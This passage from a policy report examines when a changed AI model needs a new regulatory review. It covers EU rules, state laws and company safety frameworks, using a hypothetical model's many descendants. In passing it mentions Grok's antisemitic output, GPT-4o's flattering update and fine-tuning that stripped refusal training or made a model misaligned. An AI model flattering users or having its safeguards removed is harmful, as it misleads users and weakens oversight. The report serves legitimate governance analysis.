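Model A's 472 descendants may need 472 further reviews or none, depending on what the regulator licensed. The regulator could license one file of weights, everything that descends from one pretraining run, the process the developer uses to train new versions, the complete system that people use, or the company itself. Each choice implies a different test of whether a changed model still counts as the same model. The table applies these tests to Model A over its first 90 days.

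| Licensed object | The license covers a version if | Reviews in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One weights file | its weights are identical to the approved ones | 473: the baseline and 472 descendants |
| One lineage | it descends from the same pretraining run | 1 |
| A training recipe | it came from the approved procedure and passed the approved tests | 4, or 473 if new data make a new recipe |
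| The deployed system | its weights, instructions, tools and safeguards all match | 485, if the developer also changes the instructions or tools 12 times |
| The developer | the licensed company made it | 1, of the company |

### A file of weights or a whole system

A license for one weights file is the easiest to state precisely, because two files either match digit for digit or don't. But this test doesn't distinguish trivial differences from dangerous ones. An 8-bit copy of Model A would need its own review, even though Kurtić, Marques and colleagues found that models lose almost no accuracy in a good 8-bit conversion. The test also works only when there are separate files to compare. Model A's online-learning offshoot saves four files a day, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model that learns continuously has no natural point at which a new version begins.

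A license that covers only a model's main file leaves a loophole for fine-tuning. If Model A's customers fine-tune it with LoRA, the approved file stays unaltered, but each answer also depends on an adapter, a small file of added weights that no official has examined. A regulator who checked only the main file would count none of the 40 customer variants as changed. To close the loophole, the license would have to cover every weight that contributes to an answer.

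A license for the weights would still leave out everything around them. The code change behind Grok's antisemitic posts didn't alter the weights, so such a license would have remained valid. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, Elon Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI removed the old code, reworked the surrounding system and published the new system prompt. When a weights license fails in this way, users report harmful behavior, but the approved weights still pass when officials retest them.

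A license for the whole system would have covered that change. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, uses a definition of an AI system that includes the models, the interface and the configuration that connects them. A license based on that definition would list the weights, the system prompt, the tools, the filters and perhaps the computation allowed for each answer. It would also have covered the new classifier that brought Fable 5 back.

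A system can change without anyone deciding to change it. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish learning within a conversation, learning through stored notes that carry over to later conversations, and learning that alters the weights. Chatbots in wide use already do the first two. Two customers who start with identical copies of Model A may therefore have noticeably different systems a month later, even if the developer has released nothing new. If the license counts memories as part of the system, each user's version needs its own review, but if it leaves them out, testers using a new account can miss a fault that developed in a long-used one. Pacchiardi and colleagues would ideally test a system after every adaptation, but they consider that infeasible when the changes are frequent and differ from user to user.

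### One model from pretraining onward

The European Union chose the lineage, with one restriction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act's duties for providers, the companies that supply such models. Providers assess the risks themselves and the Commission supervises, so these duties are not a license in the American sense. But the Commission also had to decide what counts as one model.

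Under paragraph 23, a model's life begins with its "large pre-training run", not with any smaller experimental runs before it. Anything the same provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of that life, whether before or after release. If another company modifies the model, a separate test based on computing power determines whether that company has become a provider too. For Model A, all 72 refreshed versions and 360 online-learning checkpoints would legally be the same model that the developer first put on the market. Only the 40 customer variants might be treated differently.

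The Commission defines models broadly because developers build them through an interlinked process, with techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Suppose Model A's developer merges its fifth and eighth refreshes, distills the result into a smaller model and rounds that model's weights to 4 bits. At any of these steps, a regulator could argue that the result is a new model, and the developer could disagree. The broad definition avoids this dispute as long as every version comes from one pretraining run. It is less helpful when a developer merges models from two runs, or distills into a student model with its own pretraining run. Paragraph 23 mentions merging and distillation as reasons for a broad definition but does not settle those cases.

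The European Commission had considered a narrower rule. Its April 2025 working document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), separated "distinct models" from "model versions". For the most powerful class of models, it would have presumed that a provider's own further training created a distinct model once it used more than roughly 3×10^24 operations. That is 1% of the operations used to pretrain Model A, so a substantial refresh could have exceeded that threshold. The final text dropped this presumption. According to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025), the computing-power test now applies only to other companies, and the original provider's later work never creates a new model.

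The drawback is that one name can cover very different capabilities. Model A's twelfth refresh might be able to plan a cyberattack that the approved baseline could not, and it would still be Model A. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports lawyers' observations that institutions quickly changed what downloadable models could do by fine-tuning them, without especially large datasets and with far less computing power than the test for other companies requires. Outsiders made these changes, but the same training would have the same effect if the original provider ran it.

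Tying a model's identity to pretraining made more sense when pretraining drove most of the progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes that period as convenient for regulators, who could see which companies were scaling up by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources that went into it. The more a model gains from later training, the less officials can learn from its pretraining run about the version in service.

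Europe reduces the risk created by its broad definition by attaching continuing duties to it. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough work "at regular intervals and before key decisions". They must also keep the model's documentation up to date. If a regulator used the same definition for a one-time license without these duties, the developer could keep changing an approved model indefinitely. In Europe, the more likely failure is that providers stop carrying out the duties. An inspector could detect this by comparing the version on sale with the one described in the latest risk assessment.

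The rules also leave a gap for older models. The European Commission gives models on the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reads the guidelines as treating the original provider's later work on such a model as part of the same model, so a company seems able to greatly improve its old model and keep the later deadline. On the firm's reading, an outsider who changed the same model enough would have to comply immediately for the modified version.

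The definition may not survive a legal challenge. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a provider's own fine-tuning never produces a new model.

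### The recipe instead of the result

A regulator could also approve the way a developer makes new versions instead of approving each version. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration issues one certificate for an aircraft's design and another for manufacturing duplicates of it. The manufacturing certificate makes sense because a good factory turns out nearly identical aircraft, but training an AI model is less repeatable.

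Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, define a model recipe as everything that determines the result of training except chance, including the starting model, the data, the training method and its settings, the software, and the rules for what may vary at random. A checkpoint is one sample of what the recipe can produce. The researchers tested 36 recipes for fine-tuning a language model to detect made-up answers to questions, using nine models of up to 14 billion weights and four amounts of training data. They ran each recipe 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. Between runs of the same recipe, they changed only the random seed, which is a number that controls things like which examples the model gets and in what order. A run failed if the finished detector scored below 70% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

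Most of one recipe's 59 runs scored about 97%, but 12 fell below the bar, several of them scoring close to chance. The average was 88.4%, a score almost no run produced. An official who tested one good checkpoint from this recipe would have had no warning that about one rerun in five would fail. Average scores were not much better as a guide. Of the 27 recipes whose average cleared the bar, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

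Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card", a short document that reports how many times the developer ran the recipe, how many runs failed, and the highest failure rate that is still plausible given those counts. The developer must fix the passing score, the tolerable failure rate and the number of runs beforehand. The logic is simplest when no run fails. If a recipe fails with probability ε, the chance of N clean runs in a row is

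(1 − ε)^N

To show that a recipe's failure rate is at most ε, the developer needs enough runs that a worse recipe would have at most a probability δ of passing them all and being wrongly approved. With ε and δ both set at 10%, that takes 22 runs without a failure. At 5% it takes 59, and at 1% it takes 459. A recipe with three failures in 59 runs has an observed failure rate of 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, so the card would record a 10% limit as "not established".

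This standard is strict, and it worked much better than averages. The researchers applied each rule to 29 of a recipe's runs and then checked the other 30. In 48% of the cases where a recipe was approved on its average, more than 10% of the other runs failed. With recipe cards, this happened in only 0.6% of approvals. But even with all 59 runs, the cards established only 9 of the 36 recipes.

The most awkward finding for licensing is that a recipe that works reliably on one kind of data can fail on another. A recipe based on BERT-base, a small older model, never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers. The same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues and 5 of 29 on summaries. The researchers therefore treat the same procedure with new data as a new recipe. Under that definition, a recipe license doesn't reduce the number of reviews Model A's regulator must do, because every refresh,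 customer variant and online-learning checkpoint uses new data or a different procedure. The table's figure of four reviews assumes a looser license, with one review each for the baseline, the refresh procedure, the customers' fine-tuning service and the online-learning loop. A regulator would want this version, but the BERT-base results are a strong reason to distrust it unless the license also limits what data can be used for training.

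Repeated training also takes a lot of computation for large models. Choi and colleagues needed under seven minutes to train and test BERT-base 59 times, and about 2.6 hours for their largest model. If one refresh of Model A took 1% of the original training computation, 22 runs would take 22% of it, and 459 runs would take more than four and a half times the original amount. Recipe cards look practical for a service that fine-tunes small adapters for many customers, but much less practical for the developer's main updates. The experiments tested small classifiers on a single score, so they don't show how often a refresh of a frontier model would go wrong.

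Models trained with a good recipe still need testing. Choi and colleagues would require a check on every trained model, so under the looser license the developer would still run its acceptance tests 472 times. Faults that those tests don't measure would still get through, as they did in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. A recipe license would probably fail in the same way, with complaints about a version that had passed every test. A dishonest developer could also leave failed runs off its card, and Choi and colleagues concede that no outsider can confirm that it counted every one. Medical regulators already approve planned updates in advance through change control plans, and Choi and colleagues suggest that a recipe card could supply one of the acceptance criteria.

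### The company instead of the model

The most radical answer is to regulate mainly the companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which they wrote before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office. They think no general definition of a "new" model will work. A strict one would require a disclosure every time a developer slightly adjusted some weights. A looser one would have to name in advance the technical features that make a change dangerous, and nobody knows yet which features those are.

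Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous propensities in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how demanding the rules should be, and their options range from disclosure to operating licenses and constant inspections like those for nuclear power.

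Some proponents of licensing developers rather than individual models compare AI developers to banks. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The comparison fits Model A well because its developer changes it several times a day.

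Company-wide rules also cover dangers that licenses for individual models would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Each might pass its own review, but the two could be dangerous together. A developer might also guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, and that risk doesn't depend on the properties of any released model.

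With a license of this kind, Model A's developer would need one approval and perhaps one inspection in the 90 days, and the license would cover all 432 of its own later versions. It would not cover the 40 customer variants unless the customers were themselves spending at that level. The other weakness is that a well-run company can still release a bad version. The company's procedures might all be in order while no official could tell which version had caused the harm, or whether anyone outside the company had ever tested it. A license for the company therefore works better if it also names an approved baseline, so that an inspector who arrives in the third month has something to compare the current model with.

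Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to try to stay under the threshold by spreading their spending across subsidiaries. They argue that courts and banking regulators have long experience of treating companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. This seems right. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from smaller companies. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, rules for the largest developers would still be needed but would not be enough.

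There is also disagreement over using company size as the threshold. LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), a response to a draft report on AI policy in California, prefers computing-power thresholds for now, combined with other measures, because computing power is clear, measurable and verifiable. The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), lists further options, including the number of a model's commercial users. But the test for which companies to regulate can be separate from what the rules cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider a hybrid in which training one model with 10^26 operations brings its maker under company-wide rules. Model A, trained with three times that many operations, would bring its developer under those rules.

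The harder problem is that someone must still decide which changes matter under their scheme. "Substantial capability gain" is no easier to apply to Model A's seventh refresh than "new model" is, and the developer would make the first judgment. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such gains will be difficult to detect and measure, but they argue that a regulator should be trying to do so anyway, whereas arguing over whether two files are the same model does nothing for safety.

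This approach is gaining some support in the United States. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, three states have passed laws on developers' safety frameworks. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer.

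### Learning in users' hands

Regulating the developer works best while the developer controls how its models change, and Wilf-Townsend argues that online learning could weaken that control. AI companies are an ideal target for regulation today because the people who understand the models best also shape their capabilities and safeguards. If models learn permanently from each user, some of that control moves to users like the insurance agent. Rules about a company's conduct during development would then have less influence on the model that does the harm, and the company might be harder to hold liable. He still sees other good reasons to regulate companies.

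One reply is that someone has to let the model learn. Wilf-Townsend himself suggests that regulators might instead control how developers allow their models to change. They could, for instance, require a developer to limit what a user's copy can learn, or to keep the ability to reset it. The insurance agent would still cause the change, but the developer would have chosen to allow such changes.

*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay that opposes fixing safety rules now, suggests that if a provider updates its model every day, the government could inspect the provider monthly or quarterly instead of relying on a single test before release. The essay also gives an economic reason to expect large organizations to keep running the models. Hardware is efficient only when one set of weights answers many requests at once, more than 2,400 by the essay's rough estimate for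 one large model. A person running a private, fully retrained copy for one conversation at a time might need over 100 times as much computing power per answer.

The essay acknowledges that this argument is weaker if each user's learning fits into a small adapter, because many adapters can share one base model. But the company would still host the adapters, so it could log their changes, test them or switch them off. Users would gain only limited control, and the company's license could require it to supervise what they teach its model.

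The reply fails for models whose weights anyone can download. Once a user has a copy, the developer can't inspect it, reset it or even know that it exists. Publishing the weights is therefore the developer's last effective decision about how the model may change, so a license for the developer would have to cover that decision before the developer publishes.

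## How current rules decide when a changed model needs a new review

When someone other than the original developer changes a model, a regulator must first decide who is responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

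### A third of the original computation

Model A took 3×10^26 operations to train, so the threshold for its customers is 10^26. If each of the 40 customers uses 10^21 operations for fine-tuning, none of them becomes a provider, because each reaches only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Even all 40 together would reach only a 2,500th of it.

Customers often can't find out or estimate how much computation went into a model, so the guidelines provide fallback thresholds. If the original model is in the AI Act's top class, models with "systemic risk", the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in that class. For other general-purpose models, the fallback is a third of 10^23. A developer's secrecy can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers. A customer who can't find out or estimate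 Model A's training computation faces a threshold 30 times lower than one who knows the figure, though a fine-tune of 10^21 operations is still more than 3,000 times too small to reach it.

The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because the same lesson costs more to teach to a larger model. A common rule of thumb for the cost of training is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens read

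Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of weights unchanged, so that number cancels out when one compares the modification with the original training. The test is then roughly whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. If Model A has 500 billion weights, its developer trained it on about 100 trillion tokens. A customer would then become a provider after training it on about 33 trillion more tokens, whereas 10^21 operations are enough for about 330 million.

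The Commission set the line this high because it expects a modification on that scale to change a model significantly, and in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen in its risk assessment. So much training also implies a lot of new data, which may raise copyright questions. The guidelines give no measurements showing that changes become significant at a third rather than a tenth.

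A modifier who passes the threshold usually has to document only the modification. But if the original model is in the top class, the law presumes that the modified model is too. The modifier, as its new provider, must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do and accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier suggest that computation is an especially poor proxy for safety. Ten examples were enough to undo refusal training, and 6,000 made GPT-4o misaligned. If each of those 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, training Model A on them once would take about 9×10^18 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the threshold.

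The Commission calls the one-third figure only "indicative". The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so officials could treat the maker of a dangerous variant as a provider even if the variant took little compute to make. But a company so far below the line has little reason to ask whether it is an exception. The rule also determines only who is responsible for a variant, not whether it is safe. Presumably the original provider can be expected to foresee all but the largest modifications, including the removal of safeguards with a handful of examples.

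The 40 customers may not count as outsiders. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, and gives fine-tuning through a developer's online service as an example. If Model A's customers upload their data and the developer trains and hosts the adapters, a regulator could treat all 40 variants as the developer's own work. They would then be versions of the same model, and the one-third rule would not apply.

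### Changes that alter the risk or the purpose

The AI Act has a different test for finished systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, education and medicine. The provider of such a "high-risk" system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements for data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" legally counts as new and needs another assessment.

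Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through this test for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Article 3(23) of the Act has two parts:

substantial modification = the original assessment did not foresee or plan the change, and the change either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose

The first part excludes updates that the provider described in advance, including some kinds of online learning. The second part covers changes that a count of operations would miss, such as when a company turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool by writing a new prompt, with no training.

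The idea comes from European product law, which has long distinguished repairs from rebuilding. The Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules treats a modified product as new if someone changes its performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and the change creates a different hazard or increases the risk. The maker doesn't have to repeat tests on features the change doesn't affect, and software updates can count as maintenance as long as the product still complies.

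That last condition is harder to check for AI than for most software. An engineer who changes the brakes on a machine can usually say which tests the change affects. Usama and Qadir found that when a model is fine-tuned, the subject of the update does not predict which other answers will change.

Most of Model A's descendants are outside this rule because a general-purpose model is not itself a high-risk system. But the rule could apply if one of the 40 customers used its variant in a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Schnurr describes a similar tool that a retailer later uses to judge its own employees for promotion. The retailer gives it performance reviews and attendance records, then adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks this would probably be a substantial modification. Because the retailer made the change, it would become the provider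 and have to arrange the new assessment.

He then considers changes that are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, without altering it. It might retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different demographic groups. It might use the vendor's settings page to reweight the scores and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets interviews even though the code and training data stay the same. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version.

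If the hiring tool automatically switched to each refresh of Model A, its vendor would have to check twelve times in 90 days whether the tool still complied. The answer would depend partly on what the tool's original assessment had anticipated, so two vendors could receive the same refresh and only one might need a new assessment. As Schnurr points out, this gives providers a reason to think strategically about how broadly they define the original assessment. A broader one takes more work at the start but covers more later changes.

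Schnurr's hospital example shows a risk that no single provider may notice. One AI system estimates how likely a patient is to die or have serious complications after surgery. A second system uses that score to advise on anesthesia, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A fourth uses the ward system's output to help allocate beds. The maker of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, under a plan that its assessment already covered, and its scores become more accurate for elderly people. The ward system now receives scores on a different scale from those its maker tested, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Article 3(23) compares one system with its own earlier assessment, so every system in this example might pass while the hospital's combined system became more dangerous.

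For general-purpose assistants, there may be no earlier assessment to compare with. An employer could license a chatbot for all its staff, and people in the personnel department might start using it to summarize CVs, and some might then ask it to compare candidates. At some point the employer is using the chatbot for hiring, and the law could treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system, although no manager decided to build one. An agent with access to the company's files might also start doing this work while carrying out a broader instruction. A low threshold for treating employers as providers would cover a great many ordinary employers, but a high one would let hiring decisions depend on a system that nobody had assessed for that purpose.

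It can also be unclear whether an updated version has been released. Developers often send a small share of users to a new version and compare the results with the old one. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, it allows such tests under rules that require a written plan and the consent of the people involved. Schnurr finds no equivalent rules for general-purpose models. If Model A's developer tries its seventh refresh on 1% of users, a lawyer could argue either that the refresh is still under development or that it is already on the market.

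The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so this isn't a daily problem for companies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for listed uses such as hiring and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, and only one standard had appeared by October. In June, according to Schnurr, the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidance on what makes a modification substantial.

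### Continuous assessment under the European code

The developer of Model A, by contrast, already has continuing duties under the AI Act. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a procedure for meeting them. Independent experts led the drafting in 2025, and companies choose whether to sign. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act, but the code is the most detailed official account of when a changed model needs another review.

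The code has a light review and a full one. In the light review, under Measure 1.2, each company must set "trigger points" at which it will run quick tests, such as automated benchmarks. It can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access. It can also run the tests when a model gets new tools or more computation per answer. The company must describe and justify its choices in a document that the AI Office receives, but the code sets no intervals. The company also monitors how people use the model and tracks serious incidents. If the test results, usage or incidents look worrying, it must investigate further.

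A full reassessment starts again from the list of possible risks. The company analyzes each one, decides whether it is acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must do this before first release. Measure 7.6 requires it again when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its earlier case for calling the risks acceptable. The code's examples include:

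- further training, new tools or extra computation that materially change what the model can do or tends to do
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss, involving either this model or a similar one
- new evidence or better test methods suggesting that the old assessment was wrong

The last two can apply to a model whose weights have not changed, so a license that lapses only when the model changes would not cover them. If researchers discovered that a standard biological-weapons test had badly understated what models could do, Model A's approved baseline would need a new assessment even if the developer had stopped all training.

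The company must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. For example, it might argue that Model A is safe because the model can't work on its own for more than a few hours. If the sixth refresh can work alone for two days, the company has already identified that change as a reason for reassessment, so it will find it harder to claim that the change was immaterial.

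For a deliberate change to a model on the market, the company must finish the reassessment and the updated report before it releases the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. Once the report is updated, the company has five business days to give it to the AI Office. It can take up to 15 more business days if the office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report. The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable and does not need the office's approval before release, but officials can challenge the decision later.

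Under the code, a company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools have stayed the same, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

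That phrase is the code's main relief for minor versions. The developer picks a reference model and compares the new version with it, one risk at a time. The new version qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
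- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

If a version qualifies, the developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators for that risk or publish a summary of its report. Under the Commission's broad definition, all 12 refreshes of Model A are legally one model. The code is stricter for these comparisons because its glossary defines "model" as a single version. The developer therefore can't apply the baseline's result to the twelfth refresh just because both came from the same pretraining run.

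The rule on which models can serve as a reference also limits gradual drift. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code appeared. If the first refresh qualified only by comparison with the baseline, the developer apparently can't use it as the reference for the second. Each refresh would have to be compared with a fully assessed version, so twelve small gains could not each pass by comparison with the previous refresh. The exception for older models is generous, since they may never have had a full assessment. It probably matters little for frontier models, which score well above anything on sale in mid-2025, but it could spare some small, cheap models a full review.

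In one possible case, Model A's developer fully assesses the baseline, and the first four refreshes score about the same on the relevant benchmarks and qualify as similarly safe. The fifth is much better at finding flaws in software, so it needs a full reassessment before release. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of test. At one refresh every seven or eight days, three more would be due before testing ended. If no later refresh brought further gains, the developer would have completed two full assessments in 90 days, and the first six-month report would still be three months away.

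The code suits the online-learning offshoot less well. If its developer set a trigger point every ten days, only nine of 360 checkpoints would get light tests. The other 351 could go into service under the code without a separate test, unless monitoring revealed a problem. A shorter interval would cover more checkpoints, but the developer chooses its length.

The words "materially" and "reasonable grounds" also leave a lot to the company's judgment. Before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, a developer in OpenAI's position would have had little reason to think that its safety case had weakened. The code's monitoring duty, which can include collecting users' complaints, might have revealed the problem within days, but only once the public was using the new version. The similarly-safe test has the same weakness, because its benchmarks can reveal a rise in capability, but for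 propensities it relies on differences the developer already knows about.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

American state law requires much less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines "frontier models" as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The National Law Review lists the reporting requirement among the duties already in force.

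The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, sets its own test for when a changed model needs a new report. The developer must describe this test in a published safety framework and follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if it doesn't. The developer can change the test, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

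Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a framework. The law doesn't define "substantial modification", and these developers have no document of their own that defines it.

The required contents of the report also depend on the developer's size. Every developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A refresh that made Model A flatter its users or discriminate against job applicants could be substantial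 in the ordinary sense without affecting any of these summaries.

SB 53 handles accumulated training better than it handles the meaning of "substantial". Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Model A exceeds the threshold from the start, but a smaller model could cross it through routine refreshes. If a model is pretrained with 9×10^25 operations and each refresh adds 1% of that figure, the total after eleven refreshes is 9.99×10^25, just under the threshold. The twelfth brings it to about 1.01×10^26, which makes the model a frontier model even though no single refresh was large.

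New York's version is the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and again in amended form on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows SB 53, with a few important differences. The trigger for updated models is the same in both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's duty to publish a report with a new or substantially modified frontier model.

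Neither law seems to cover Model A's 40 customers. SB 53's threshold is based on the computing power that a person has used or intends to use, and 10^21 operations is far below 10^26. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The customers' variants may still cause incidents that the original developer has to report. In a memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor says that if an unaffiliated company has modified the model, the developer's report may explain the limits of what the developer knows. That is a sensible concession, but it means that the only company with a duty to report may be unable to say what went wrong.

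California nearly adopted a numerical rule for variants. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the version would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take its risks into account. For Model A, the computing threshold would have been a tenth of the computation used in the original training, compared with a third in Europe. California's threshold was also fixed, so it would have become a shrinking fraction of the original training as models grew.

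SB 53 dropped this arrangement, and later amendments softened the new bill as well, including, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, by requiring a less stringent report from developers with revenue under $500 million. The resulting rules are simpler for companies to follow, but no one in California now has a specific duty to assess a dangerous variant that a small outside company makes with little computation, a case SB 1047 would have covered.

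### The companies' own triggers

SB 53 lets large developers decide what counts as a substantial modification, so the details of their safety frameworks now matter legally. Companies had been writing these frameworks for years before the law took effect, and the earlier versions show how much companies can differ on when a changed model needs a new review.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so a developer that gets twice as much from each operation has doubled it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated,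 up from three months in the original policy a year earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, significant changes in how the company deployed an existing one, and incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability, but it set no compute or time thresholds.

If each of Model A's 12 refreshes took 1% of the original training, together they would add 12%, far short of the fourfold increase in the computing triggers unless the developer's methods had improved enormously. The time limits would matter more. A three-month rule would require one new round of tests at about the end of the 90 days, while a six-month rule would require none until the developer had released another dozen refreshes. OpenAI's wording could cover the fifth refresh as soon as someone noticed its leap in hacking skill, but developers are least likely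 to have planned tests for "unexpectedly" large gains.

With a time limit, nobody needs to judge whether a change is important, but a dangerous version can stay in service until the next review is due. Anthropic doubled that possible delay when it changed its limit from three months to six, and a company could make a similar change today under SB 53 by publishing it with a justification.

The table compares the tests. The last row describes the frameworks of 2024 and 2025, which their authors may since have replaced.

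| Rule | Test for a changed model | Who decides | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission's one-third guideline | An outsider's modification uses more than a third of the original training computation | The modifier first, then the Commission | Cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards or adds dangerous skills |
| AI Act, Article 3(23), from December 2027 | An unplanned change affects a high-risk system's compliance or intended purpose | The provider or modifier first, then assessment bodies and national authorities | Small updates that add up, risks from linked systems, assistants with no assessed baseline |
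| EU Code of Practice | Something has materially undermined the case that the risks are acceptable, or six months have passed | The company, with reports to the AI Office | Changes in propensity that the company doesn't measure, most checkpoints between trigger points |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | The developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer; in California, large ones must publish their method | Variants by small outside companies, harms short of catastrophe |
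| Company frameworks, 2024–2025 versions | A multiple of effective compute, a period of months or a significant gain in capability | The company | Sudden changes between scheduled tests, gains nobody thought to test for |

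## Approving planned changes in advance: the record in medical devices

Under most of these rules, a company has to judge each change to its model as it comes. Medical regulators offer an alternative, in which the maker describes its planned updates in the original application and the regulator approves them together with the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been developing this approach since 2019 for AI in medical devices, such as software that reads scans.

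### Locked and adaptive algorithms

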